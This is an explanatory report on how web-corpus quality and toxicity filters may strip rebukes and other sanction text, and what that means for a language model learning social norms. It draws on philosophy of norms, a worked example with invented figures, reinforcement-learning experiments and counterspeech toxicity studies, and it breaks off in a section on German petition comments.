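# How pretraining quality and toxicity filters strip sanction text from corpora

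## What sanction text is and how a pretraining corpus is made

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Most of that text comes from web pages, and corpus builders discard most of what they collect. Their programs extract the readable text from each page, drop pages that look like spam or gibberish, delete copies, and often score the rest for quality or offensiveness. The builders want to improve benchmark results and make models less abusive. The same filters may also remove text in which people tell each other off, and with it the evidence that people expect a behaviour of one another rather than just happen to share it.

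In an invented example, a newcomer to a forum for people who restore old radios asks why his set hums. After two hours without an answer, he posts "anyone??" to push his thread back to the top. A regular replies: "We don't bump threads here. People answer when they get home from work. Read the pinned post before you waste everyone's evening." The newcomer apologizes, says he hadn't seen the pinned post, and promises it won't happen again.

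The regular's reply is sanction text, meaning text in which someone rebukes, corrects, mocks, warns or punishes another for breaking a norm. The thread is a linked exchange, meaning a single document that contains the breach followed by the response to it. Both parts are needed, because the reply does not show what bumping looks like, and "anyone??" looks like ordinary forum behaviour without the reply. The apology also shows that the target took the criticism as fair.

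Sanction text takes many forms, which differ in the surface features a filter can react to. A polite correction ("just so you know, we put the model number in the title") contains no rude words. A scolding, like the regular's, is irritated but still states the rule. An insult may not state the rule at all. "Learn to read, idiot" punishes the newcomer for bumping, but only someone who has read the thread could know that. A ban may leave one line on the page, or nothing. A formal judgment, such as a court ruling, sets out the rule, the breach and the penalty in pages of careful prose.

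Moderator notices often use stock wording, and some barely look like sanctions. A 2018 post on the community site MetaFilter, *"UYA" notices and face-saving in moderation systems*, describes how MIT's Athena computing system dealt with harassment in the 1990s. The notice to an accused user began "Someone using your account…" and advised changing the password in case someone had broken in. According to the post, the behaviour nearly always stopped after the notice. The notice worked as a rebuke, but its wording contains almost nothing that a toxicity classifier would score as toxic.

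Hostility alone does not make a text a sanction. If a stranger sees the newcomer's surname and writes that his kind should go home, that is abuse, and it enforces no norm that the forum's members hold each other to. A member who tells the stranger to stop is producing sanction text, of a kind researchers call counterspeech. Abuse and sanctions can be hard to tell apart in practice, since harassers often claim to be punishing their targets for something. The difference is whether the community would accept the criticism as warranted, which is rarely clear from a single comment.

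The forum's pinned rules post is not sanction text either, because nobody in it has broken a rule. In *Netiquette*, Scheuermann and Taylor (1997) collected the most common advice from guides for early internet users: think first, be concise, don't flame (send hostile messages), and don't take offence easily. Such a list doesn't show which items anybody enforced, and Scheuermann and Taylor noted that breaches "do not always bring retribution".

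### Norms and mere regularities

In this report, a norm is a pattern of behaviour that people hold each other to, so that breaches draw criticism that others accept as warranted. A mere regularity is a common pattern that nobody has to follow. A camera over a street would show nearly everyone queuing at bus stops and carrying umbrellas in the rain, but people would criticise only those who jumped the queue. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who uses the umbrella example in *Norms in the Wild*, points out that people use umbrellas whatever their neighbours do, whereas they follow a social norm because of what they expect others to do, approve of and possibly punish.

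Queueing is a good case because researchers have studied how people react when someone breaks the rule. Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, presented line-cutting scenarios to fans waiting overnight for places near the stage. Cutting upset the fans even when it happened behind them and did not affect their own places, which self-interest would not explain. *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2018) describes a surprisingly complex set of unwritten rules and exceptions that keep queues stable without help from the law.

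But even a firm norm leaves many breaches unpunished. *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* (2008) summarises an experiment by the psychologist Stanley Milgram in which a confederate cut into a real queue in front of other confederates, who were already standing there and did not react. When two of these passive confederates stood between the intruder and the next real customer, objections fell to 5%. This is one condition of one face-to-face experiment, and the figure may not carry over to forums. It still suggests that sanctions can be scarce before any filter runs, and when only a few breaches draw a response, losing those responses matters more.

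Most regulars on the radio forum end their posts with a list of the radios they own, but nobody rebukes a newcomer who leaves it off. Members do rebuke people for bumping threads. If every rebuke were deleted from the forum's archive, listing one's radios and not bumping threads would both look like habits that most members share.

### From web page to training text

Pipelines differ more in the order and strictness of their steps than in which steps they use. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on data curation, calls the core design of existing pipelines "largely homogeneous".

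The first step is the crawl, in which a program fetches pages and stores their HTML. Most builders of open corpora skip this step and start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots taken since 2007. The pages a crawler finds have already been through moderation. To give a sense of the scale, *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) set aside 1,051,623 replies to removed comments while cleaning a dataset for research on norm violations, because moderators had said that removing a comment sometimes removes every reply to it. A rebuke under an offending comment can therefore be removed before a crawler reaches the page. The paper also set aside 101,502 warnings from AutoModerator, Reddit's rule-based moderation bot.

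Text extraction then turns the HTML into plain text. It keeps some blocks of a page and drops others, so it determines whether a comment section is kept at all. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents a 15-trillion-token open corpus from the company Hugging Face. The researchers found that Common Crawl's ready-made text files kept too many menus and too much boilerplate, so they ran their own extraction on the HTML.

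Language identification acts on whole documents. FineWeb keeps a page if a small classifier gives it a score of at least 0.65 for English.

Heuristic filters are fixed rules on surface features such as line length, punctuation, repetition or listed words. Some delete single lines and others delete whole documents. For C4, an older corpus still in use, the builders dropped lines without closing punctuation and threw out any page that contained a word from a blocklist. Most pipelines also use blocklists of web addresses early on to remove entire pages or sites.

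Deduplication removes text that repeats, or nearly repeats, other text, and can target anything from single lines to whole documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes three passes over its web data. The first removes exact copies of documents, the second removes near copies, and the third cuts repeated strings of 500 bytes or more from the remaining documents.

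Quality classifiers are trained models that score a whole document by its similarity to text the corpus builders prefer or by its educational value. They can remove most of a corpus. Penedo and colleagues report that the educational subset of FineWeb contains 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

Toxicity classifiers score text for rudeness, insult or hate, usually by document but in some pipelines by sentence. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) repeats a common definition of toxicity: "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". This definition considers the manner and effect of the language, but not whether the target deserved it. A scolding can easily meet it, and a ban is meant to make someone leave.

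Not every pipeline uses a toxicity classifier. FineWeb's final recipe has none, while Dolma, the predecessor of the Olmo 3 corpus, used both rules and a classifier. Other pipelines filter toxicity with only a list. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) sorts the common methods into lists of web addresses, lists of words, and classifiers. Some newer pipelines score quality and toxicity in one stage. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), for example, uses a language model to judge both for a Hindi corpus.

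In the last step, mixing, builders decide how much of each source and topic goes into training. Mixing acts on whole collections, and it can repeat documents as well as drop them. The final web text mix in *Olmo 3* is weighted heavily towards science and software. One example curve in the report drops the bottom 40% of documents by quality score and repeats the top 5% seven times.

The order of these steps varies. Wang and colleagues describe the usual order as quality filtering, then deduplication, then toxicity filtering, but the Olmo 3 pipeline identifies languages only after most of the heuristic rules have run.

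The unit a step acts on affects sanction text more than the step's place in the order. A step that acts on whole documents removes the newcomer's bump and the regular's rebuke together, but one that acts on lines or passages can delete the rebuke and keep the bump, so the page shows a breach with no objection to it.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) distinguishes negatively defined filters, which remove a specified kind of text and keep the rest, from positively defined filters, which keep a specified kind and remove the rest. A negative filter may remove an angry rebuke because it resembles an insult. A polite correction would pass that filter, but a positive filter that selects for encyclopedia-like text may still remove it, since a thread about bumping and mains hum does not read much like an encyclopedia.

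### Retention rates and the missing measurement

The retention rate is the share of a given kind of text that survives a filter. Corpus builders already publish it for documents in general. In *CuraWeb* (2026), exact deduplication reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, a retention rate of 22.4%, and 94.5% of those then passed a blacklist of web addresses. Olmo 3's heuristic filters reduced 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, and deduplication reduced those to 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original number. Many of the lost documents were repeat crawls of the same page. These overall rates also don't show how much sanction text survived, because its retention rate may be higher or lower than the average.

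A step selectively removes sanction text if it keeps that text at a lower rate than comparable text without sanctions. Each rate is the share of text reaching the step that the step keeps, so the ratios between the two rates multiply along the pipeline. If each of five steps keeps sanction text at 0.9 times the rate of the comparison text, the combined ratio is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Relative to the comparison text, the finished corpus then holds about 41% less sanction text than the crawl did, even though no single step would look alarming.

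Measuring selective removal depends on which text counts as "comparable". Filters would probably remove both forum rebukes and friendly forum chatter at a higher rate than encyclopedia articles, so comparing rebukes with those articles would mostly measure how filters treat forums. A fairer comparison is with replies of similar length, from similar threads, that rebuke nobody. Even that comparison misses wholesale loss. A filter that deletes every forum thread is not selective in this sense, yet it leaves a corpus with far fewer rebukes. Both kinds of loss affect what a model can learn, and they need separate estimates.

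No published study appears to have measured the retention rate of sanction text at any step. Several audits have a suitable design but compare other kinds of text. *Data Caricatures* (2025) scored texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English with 16 automated filters, and 13 of them were more likely to remove the African American Language texts. The same procedure with sanction labels instead of dialect labels would come close to measuring retention for classifiers. *AboutMe* (2024) groups web pages by how their owners describe themselves, and *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) counts the mentions of named entities that each filter removes.

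In the closest study so far, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters over Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin, and asked human annotators which of 500 sentences they would remove. The audit examines individual sentences, the scale at which rebukes occur, and checks the filters against human judgment. But it doesn't label whether a sentence rebukes anyone, and annotators could not easily judge this from single sentences, because "read the pinned post" can be a rebuke or friendly help depending on the comment above it.

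## Theory: why selective removal of rebukes misleads a learner

Losing a rebuke matters only if it held information that the rest of the corpus lacks. The philosophy of law gives a reason to think rebukes hold such information. In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) asked how a group that goes to the cinema every Saturday night differs from a group whose men bare their heads in church. Both behaviours are general and both have exceptions, so an observer who only counted how often each occurred would find two regularities of the same kind.

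The difference appears when someone deviates. If a member of the first group stays at home, nobody has to object. If a man keeps his hat on in church, the others see it as a fault and a good reason to criticise him, and usually he does too. Hart allowed for a minority of hardened offenders who don't, but he declined to say how large that minority could grow before the rule stopped existing.

The criticism reflects what Hart called the internal aspect of a rule, which is that at least some members treat the behaviour as a standard for the whole group. Chess players, for example, not only move the queen in the same way but also have views about how everyone should move it. People can hold such views without feeling compelled, but they express them in criticism (including self-criticism), demands that others conform, and admissions that a criticism was fair. They do this with words like "ought",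 "must" and "wrong", often in writing, so a text corpus can contain evidence of a rule's internal aspect.

### What later theories make of criticism

Other philosophers give criticism a smaller role. Lewis (1969), in *Coordination and Convention*, defined a convention as a regularity that solves a coordination problem, where people mainly want their actions to fit together. In his first, rough version, everyone conforms, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. Local telephone calls in his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut out after three minutes, and residents settled on a convention that the original caller would ring back. It needed no enforcement, because both parties wanted to finish the call. Lewis also thought the highway patrol's penalties were superfluous where they agreed with the convention of driving on the right, since drivers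 already want to be on the same side as everyone else.

Lewis still expected breaches of convention to annoy people. Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, quote a later passage in which he calls any convention a socially enforced norm, because "failure to conform tends to evoke unfavourable responses from others". On this account, rebukes are a by-product of conventions, and a convention could last for decades without them. Southwood and Eriksson think it is a mistake to treat conventions as norms. They argue that conventions help people coordinate, whereas norms make people accountable to one another, and that accepting a norm includes being disposed to criticise those who break it.

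Guala's *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions* describes an experiment in which groups of three players, who could not communicate, earned tokens whenever all three picked the same colour. After nine rounds, one player learned that the payoffs had changed. Sticking with the group's colour would now give everyone 200 tokens, while switching would give her 300 and the others nothing. Only 29% of players in this position switched, compared with 68% in a one-shot version of the same choice. Playing together for nine rounds had apparently created some obligation, although nobody had rebuked anybody. A learner that infers a weak obligation from a stable regularity would therefore sometimes be right.

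*The Rules We Live By* (Bicchieri, 2006) defines social norms for situations where people's interests partly conflict. A behavioural rule is a social norm if enough people know that it exists and applies, and prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it. For some people, the preference also depends on believing that they may be sanctioned if they don't. Bicchieri writes that social norms "may not be enforced at all", but when people do enforce them, the sanctions range from gossip and open censure to ostracism.

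Brennan and co-authors (2013) leave conforming behaviour out of their definition of a norm. For them, a norm exists when a significant proportion of a group hold the relevant normative attitudes and a significant proportion know it. Criticism is then a symptom of those attitudes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025), in *What Are Social Norms?*, quote this definition and reject it because they think communication makes the norm. On London Underground escalators, for example, people stand on the right and walk on the left. Locals enforce this by tutting, saying "excuse me!" in a certain tone, or standing very close to whoever is in the way. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, these small public sanctions create or maintain the norm as well as being evidence of it.

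The theories differ on whether criticism constitutes a norm, follows from it or merely reveals it. But in all of them a norm requires more than conforming behaviour, and the other ingredients (expectations, preferences, attitudes) are invisible until somebody expresses them.

### The argument, premise by premise

The worry about filtered corpora can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

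1. Norms and mere regularities can produce the same conforming text.
2. Responses to breaches tell them apart.
3. Filters remove those responses selectively.
4. Therefore a learner trained on the filtered corpus loses the distinction.

Norms and regularities can produce the same conforming text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as typically appearing as common regularities of behaviour that social sanctions maintain. When the text recording those sanctions is removed, only the regularities remain visible. Prohibitions are even harder to detect, because conforming to them often leaves no text. For example, a forum's archive doesn't record the threads that members decided not to bump. Bicchieri points out that someone who never observes a behaviour can't tell whether people forbid it or just don't do it, unless they learn what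 those people believe and expect.

Responses to breaches distinguish the two only probabilistically. Many breaches of real norms pass without comment, and people criticise plenty of behaviour that breaks no norm. If a newcomer to the radio forum mentions that he works inside sets while they are plugged in, a regular may call him an idiot because he could electrocute himself. Bicchieri separates this prudential "ought" from the "ought" of obligation, but readers often can't tell from a single angry comment which one the writer meant.

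Who gives the rebuke also matters. Gilbert (2008), in *Social Convention Revisited*, notes that not everyone is in a position to rebuke a given person, and that some rebukes are only purported ones. If one person scolds every poster for using metric units, that is poor evidence of a norm until other members start to agree. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a crowded staircase where some people shout "Walk left!", others "Walk right!" and others "Stand still!", so everyone is making demands but there is no norm. A learner therefore needs rebukes that demand the same thing, with some sign that targets or bystanders accept them.

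People typically respond to a departure from a mere regularity with surprise rather than disapproval. Guala quotes an older story of Gilbert's in which a community regularly takes tea at four. Sally invites Charles for five, and he may be a little surprised but sees nothing improper in it. "Five? That's late for tea" and "You can't have tea at five" use similar words, but only the second treats four o'clock as binding. Guala doubts that intuitions about such stories can settle what a convention is. Still, surprise and disapproval usually differ in wording, so a corpus that keeps both gives a learner some evidence for telling norms from mere regularities.

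Theory cannot establish that filters selectively remove rebukes. That is an empirical question, which depends on how heated rebukes are in practice and how each filter treats them. The premise also can't hold equally for every form of sanction text, from court rulings to insults.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow, because the filter may leave enough rebukes behind, the learner may be able to correct for the loss, or other text may supply the same information.

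### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a learner wants to know whether the radio forum has a norm against bumping threads. A bump draws a rebuke 30% of the time if the norm exists (p₁ = 0.30) and 2% of the time if it doesn't (p₀ = 0.02). A filter then removes whole threads, keeping 20% of those that contain a rebuke (r = 0.20) and 80% of the others (s = 0.80).

Take 1,000 bumps on a forum that does have the norm. Before filtering, 300 drew a rebuke and 700 did not. After filtering, 60 rebuked bumps and 560 unrebuked ones are left, so the visible rebuke rate is 60 out of 620:

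v₁ = p₁r / (p₁r + (1 − p₁)s) = 0.06 / 0.62 ≈ 9.7%

The same formula with p₀ in place of p₁ gives v₀ ≈ 0.5% for a forum without the norm.

Statisticians measure how far an observation should move a learner between two hypotheses by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 0.69 nats of evidence doubles the odds. Before filtering, one rebuked bump gives ln(0.30/0.02) ≈ 2.71 nats in favour of a norm. One unrebuked bump gives ln(0.70/0.98) ≈ −0.34 nats, which is weak evidence against. If the norm is real, the average over all bumps is

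D(p₁‖p₀) = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) ≈ 0.577 nats per breach.

At that rate, a learner who starts undecided needs about eight breaches, on average, to reach odds of 100 to 1 for the norm.

Now consider a learner who sees only the filtered threads but knows the retention rates. It can use the correct visible rates, v₁ and v₀, when it weighs each surviving thread. Only 62% of the original breaches survive, so the expected evidence per original breach is

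0.62 × D(v₁‖v₀) ≈ 0.62 × 0.198 ≈ 0.123 nats.

This is about 21% of the evidence in the unfiltered forum, and the learner now needs 38 original breaches to reach the same odds. If the filter had deleted the same volume of threads at random, 62% of the evidence would have remained. Most of the loss therefore comes from which threads the filter removed rather than how many.

The calculation leaves out the number of surviving threads, which is also evidence because the filter deletes more threads when there is a norm (38%) than when there isn't (21%). A learner who could count the deleted threads would recover 0.196 nats per breach, or 34% of the original evidence, but a finished corpus has no record of them.

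A learner who doesn't know about the filter does worse. It weighs the surviving threads as though they were a fair sample, with the original 2.71 and −0.34 nats:

v₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − v₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) ≈ 0.262 − 0.304 ≈ −0.04 nats per surviving breach.

Filtering has reversed the direction of the evidence. One rebuke outweighs about eight bumps that passed without comment, but the filtered forum has more than nine such bumps for every rebuke, so more data moves the learner further toward the wrong conclusion. After 100 surviving breaches, it has on average reached odds of roughly 65 to 1 that the forum has no norm against bumping, even though the norm exists.

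The sign flips only under fairly severe filtering. With these rebuke rates, rebuked threads must survive at less than about 29% of the rate of other threads, and in the example they survive at 25%. Five mild filtering steps could produce a ratio of 59%. The unaware learner would then see a rebuke rate of 20% and still get +0.28 nats per surviving breach, about half of what it would get from an unfiltered forum. Less filtering is needed to flip the sign when a norm is rarely enforced. If only 10% of breaches draw rebukes, the flip comes at a ratio of about 48%.

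A line-level filter that deletes three in four rebukes but keeps every bump lowers the visible rebuke rate to 7.5%. The unaware learner then gets −0.11 nats per breach, and its error is more than twice what it is under the thread-level filter at the same relative survival rate.

A language model doesn't quite match either learner. Nobody tells it the retention rates, so it can't apply the correction. But it has no prior belief that real norms draw rebukes 30% of the time, since it has seen only the filtered corpus. In that corpus, bumping draws a rebuke 9.7% of the time and a harmless habit does 0.5% of the time, a ratio of 19 to 1, compared with 15 to 1 before filtering. A model that compares behaviours with each other can still separate norms from regularities, though it needs more examples. This weakens the argument, so "loses the distinction" is too strong for a filter that treats all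 norms alike.

Filters probably affect some norms more than others. Suppose the forum enforces its rule about model numbers in titles just as often as its rule about bumping, but politely, and the filter keeps the polite corrections at the same 80% as ordinary threads. Then the visible rebuke rate is 30% for titles and 9.7% for bumps. Comparing the two within the corpus no longer helps, because the filter has biased the comparison. The model would learn to treat bumping as a much lesser offence, even though members object to both equally often. This kind of systematic error, which would affect the norms people enforce most angrily, seems a more realistic danger than the total loss of the distinction.

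### Artificial agents that learn from sanctions

The arithmetic assumes a learner that can use sanctions as evidence, as agents in some simulations do. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning, in which agents adjust their behaviour to earn more reward, to train groups of agents in two games that reward them only if the group coordinates.

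In one game, agents eat berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Everyone gains if the group plants a single colour, but half the agents prefer red, half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. In the other game, agents must agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up before apples will grow well. Each agent's colour shows what work it last did, and grey usually means it has been eating without working. Agents can zap each other with a beam. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap while the mark lasts removes the target for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score.

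The researchers gave each agent a classifier that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent currently sees. The training data consisted of every occasion on which any agent could have zapped another, with a record of whether it did. If c is the scene, z is 1 for a zap and 0 for none, M is the number of occasions and Ψ(c) is the predicted probability of a zap, the classifier learns by minimising

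L = −(1/M) Σ [z ln Ψ(c) + (1 − z) ln(1 − Ψ(c))].

Agents also received a small bonus for punishing when the classifier predicted disapproval, and paid twice as much for punishing when it did not.

Over 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the pollution game, groups with this classifier coordinated better and earned more than groups of ordinary agents. The gain came from a change in how they used zaps, though they zapped each other no less often. In the berry game, some groups even settled on blue, a colour no agent preferred, because an early accident of planting and punishing became a norm.

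An arbitrary norm, such as planting blue berries, is hard to learn without access to sanctions, because nothing about the berries explains why an agent should plant them. Vinitsky and colleagues relate this norm to "silly rules", which are neither directly harmful nor helpful. Their classifier is learned, but they credit Köster and colleagues (2022) with showing that a handwritten one can also help agents learn to enforce and comply with norms. Many forum customs are also arbitrary. A reader can work out from general knowledge why people object to theft, but not why one forum bans bumping and another encourages it.

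Vinitsky and colleagues also tested agents that see fewer sanctions. In ten runs of the pollution game, each agent's classifier learned only from the events that agent witnessed. These groups did better than ordinary agents but worse than groups with access to the full public record. The researchers suggest that fewer samples may make the learned norm noisier. This resembles the random loss of threads in the worked example, which slows the learner but doesn't mislead it.

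Nobody in these experiments deleted sanctions selectively, so they don't test whether doing so misleads a learner. But the formula for L shows how such a deletion would affect the training data. The formula counts a missed chance to punish as approval, so a filter that erased the zap but kept the scene would turn an example of disapproval into one of approval. The line-level filter does the same thing when it cuts the rebuke and leaves the bump.

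When the researchers let the classifier keep learning throughout training, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. They could not establish the cause, but they suggest that a well-enforced norm may leave few breaches to learn from, so the classifier forgets what the group used to punish. A web archive keeps its old threads, so forgetting should be less of a problem there. But people seldom break the norms they take most seriously, so a corpus has fewer linked exchanges for those norms even before filtering.

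The agents also had an easier task than a reader of forum threads, because they all knew which events counted as sanctions. They still faced some noise, since an agent could also zap a rival to get at an apple, much as people online can be rude for reasons unrelated to norms.

### Other signs of a norm

The most serious objection to the argument is that many other kinds of text also convey norms. People state rules, apologise, make excuses and praise each other, and most of that text is polite enough to get past a toxicity filter. Lewis mentions that new residents of Oberlin either learned the telephone convention through experience or heard about it from others. In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, a neighbour announces at a meeting that it has become good practice to keep the noise down after 10pm, and everyone nods. The norm exists from that moment, before anyone has broken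 it, and the minutes would record it without harsh language.

However, a stated rule may not be a working norm. Bicchieri describes a culture with laws against bribing public officers where bribery is nonetheless widespread and tolerated. A model trained only on the laws would treat the ban as a working norm. Text showing how people responded to actual bribes, or that they didn't respond, would correct this error. A corpus that kept the rules but lost the rebukes could therefore lead a model to treat ignored rules as working norms and unwritten norms as mere habits.

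Apologies are better evidence, because they show that someone accepts the standard. Hart counted self-criticism and the acknowledgement of other people's criticism among the signs of a rule. But many apologies answer a rebuke in the same thread, and a filter that deletes the thread removes both. Apologies made in advance ("sorry for the bump, but I'm desperate") and excuses offered before anyone has complained avoid this problem because they don't answer a rebuke. According to Gilbert, people usually feel a need to excuse or justify a breach of convention.

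A few such remarks could make up for a good deal of filtering. Suppose that people who bump a thread apologise in advance 5% of the time if there is a norm and 0.5% of the time if there isn't, whether or not a rebuke follows, and that the apology doesn't affect the filter. This adds about 0.07 nats per surviving breach, enough to outweigh the −0.04 that misled the unaware learner. These rates are invented too, but they show that a few apologies could restore the right answer in a case as finely balanced as this one.

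Praise helps a learner less than rebukes do, because people thank each other both for doing what the rules require and for doing more than anyone expected. For prohibitions there is usually nothing to praise, since nobody gets thanked for leaving a thread alone. Evasion can be more revealing. Bicchieri cites a study of the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people, who repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. Their secrecy makes sense only if they recognised a norm of repaying favours, even though an observer might never have seen anyone follow it. A written description of that behaviour would be valuable evidence and would contain no rebukes, but it took an anthropologist to produce one.

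The norms that depend most on rebukes are the ones people seldom write down. Bicchieri's examples are rules against staring at passers-by and against touching people one doesn't know well during a conversation. Nobody has codified these rules, and she says people can learn them only by trial and error. Southwood and Eriksson mention a similar English norm against standing too close to the person one is talking to. A foreigner who breaks such a rule finds out from someone's reaction.

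In many of these cases the reaction is a look, a step backwards or, as on the escalator, a tut, and no one writes it down, so filters can't remove it. Selective removal is a danger mainly for informal, mostly unstated norms that people enforce in writing. Online communities have many such norms because their members can sanction each other with little except words. How many of these written sanctions a toxicity filter removes depends on how often members write them in anger.

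## Observational studies: how heated rebukes are online

A toxicity filter removes rebukes selectively only if they tend to score higher than the text around them. Most research on online hostility can't show whether they do, because researchers count hostile comments without recording which ones respond to a breach. The main exception is work on counterspeech, in which researchers have sorted replies in hateful forums by whether they object to the hate, then scored both groups with the same toxicity classifier.

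### Counterspeech in hate subreddits

In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) examined 104 hate subreddits, Reddit forums where hate speech against women, black people, transgender people and other groups is common. They asked whether newcomers who posted hate speech came back after somebody objected. Newcomers who received counterspeech were about two percentage points less likely to post in another thread than similar newcomers who didn't, so the objections had some effect as sanctions.

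To find the objections among millions of comments, the researchers used GPT-4o, a commercial language model, to label about 5,500 comments from the forums. They then used those labels to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B, an open model cheap enough to run on everything. The fine-tuned model read a newcomer's comment, the comment before it and the reply to it, and labelled the newcomer's comment and the reply as hate speech, counterspeech or other speech. It labelled each pair five times, at a setting that let its answers vary, and the researchers accepted a label only if it came up at least four times. In their instructions, the researchers allowed counterspeech to be hostile or contain insults, so the method did not screen out angry objections.

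Three people then labelled 336 pairs by hand. They agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and only about 7% of the sample was counterspeech, too little to test the model properly. So the researchers also checked 100 replies that the model had labelled as counterspeech, and 81 of them were. Smaller models did much worse on the hand-labelled sample, with 26% and 34% of their counterspeech labels correct. An error rate of about one in five could shift the toxicity results in either direction, because hate speech mislabelled as counterspeech would raise the average score and mislabelled neutral replies would lower it.

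The scores came from Google Jigsaw's Perspective API, which estimates the probability that a reader would find a comment toxic. The API's definition of toxicity is almost word for word the one that Wang and colleagues repeat in their survey of training data. On average, counterspeech scored lower than hate speech. But it scored 88% higher than replies in the same forums that were neither, and about 330% higher than the average reply in 104 ordinary subreddits matched to the hate subreddits by size and activity.

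The 88% figure is the relevant one for selective removal because it compares rebukes with other replies from the same places. The larger figure also reflects the generally nasty tone of hate subreddits. If the average reply in an ordinary forum scores 1 unit of toxicity, counterspeech scores about 4.3 and other replies in hate subreddits score about 4.3 / 1.88 ≈ 2.3. By this measure, even replies in hate subreddits that aren't rebukes are about 2.3 times as toxic as replies elsewhere.

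Toxicity classifiers can mistake a quoted slur for abuse, and people who object to hate speech often quote it. To check for this, Hickey and colleagues deleted block quotations from the counterspeech, replaced common slurs with the word "person", and scored it again. The average score barely changed. This method would not have removed quotations inside a sentence, but the result suggests that the high scores come mostly from the objectors' own words, which ranged from "That's a bit of a generalization, don't you think?" to "ok incel".

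But counterspeech may be more heated than most sanction text. It answers some of the ugliest comments online, and people probably scold a racist more harshly than someone who bumps a thread. The objectors were also defending a norm that many members of those communities rejected. The regular on the radio forum can expect other members to back him up, so he has less reason to be harsh.

The breach in a hate subreddit is also unusual because it scores even higher for toxicity than the rebuke. In the invented bumping thread, the breach ("anyone??") was harmless, and a toxicity filter might catch only the rebuke. In a hate subreddit, a filter that scored each comment separately would probably remove more of the hate speech than of the objections. A larger share of the surviving hate speech might then have an objection attached, which is the opposite of the danger described so far.

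A filter that scores whole threads would delete more of the objections, often because of the hate speech they answered, even when they were politely worded. It might also delete them because of the replies they drew. Hickey and colleagues found that more toxic replies were more likely to attract a toxic response (one scoring above 0.7), but even mild counterspeech attracted more toxic responses than equally mild replies of other kinds.

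### From an average score to a removal rate

Filters usually remove text that scores above a threshold, and an average doesn't say how much text that is. Suppose that other replies in a hate subreddit average 0.20 on Perspective's scale of 0 to 1. Counterspeech, at 88% more, then averages 0.376. The 0.20 is invented, as are the distributions below, but they show how differently a filter with a threshold of 0.7 could treat the same two averages:

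- If every reply scores either 0.1 or 0.9, then 12.5% of other replies and 34.5% of counterspeech must score 0.9 to produce those averages. The filter keeps 87.5% of other replies and 65.5% of counterspeech, so counterspeech survives at about 0.75 times the rate of the comparison text.
- If no reply of either kind scores above 0.6, the filter removes nothing and there is no selective removal.
- If 12.5% of other replies score 0.9 but every piece of counterspeech scores exactly 0.376, the filter removes some of the other replies and none of the counterspeech.

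The average score limits how much of the counterspeech the filter can remove. By Markov's inequality, if scores can't be negative and their mean is μ, the share at or above a threshold t is at most μ/t. In this example, μ/t is 0.376 / 0.7, so the filter could remove anywhere from none of the counterspeech to about 54% of it.

The first case is probably the most realistic, since toxicity scores tend to cluster near the bottom, with a tail of very high ones. If so, counterspeech is more likely than other replies to cross a threshold, but the published averages don't show how much more likely. Hickey and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 to separate toxic from non-toxic counterspeech when they studied whether newcomers left. Reporting the share of each kind of reply above that threshold would give something close to a retention rate for a Perspective filter.

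A classifier's score can be a poor guide to whether a comment is uncivil. Ferreira, Cheng and Adams (2021), in *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon*, asked participants at a Linux developers' conference to judge three emails that two sentiment analysis tools had rated. Both tools rated the first email negative, but half of the participants called it civil and 30% called it uncivil. Its recipient, who was in the room, explained that the sender was a co-worker of 20 years who was not a native English speaker.

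A pipeline that filters with Perspective acts on the score, whether or not the score is fair. If Perspective rates affectionate swearing among programmers as toxic, the pipeline will delete it, even though a researcher studying programmers' manners would have to treat that rating as a mistake. The high scores for counterspeech are therefore direct evidence about such pipelines, even if much of the counterspeech was reasonable. They are weaker evidence about pipelines that use a different classifier or a word list.

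### Anger in online petitions

Petition sites offer a much larger body of public criticism. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, analysed all 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on the German site openPetition between 2010 and 2013. They studied online firestorms, in which thousands of people criticise and insult a politician, a company or another public target. They argued that much of this behaviour was norm enforcement, whereas other researchers had explained it mainly by the aggressors' personalities or the safety of anonymity. Criticising someone online takes little effort and carries little risk, so people who would never confront a stranger in the street can join in.

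The researchers measured aggression with a list of 1,481 German words that express insult, profanity or disgust. They drew the words from swearword dictionaries and from frequent words in the comments, and dropped those with an innocent second meaning, such as animal names. Of the comments, 20.62% contained at least one listed word, and about 9% contained two to fifteen.

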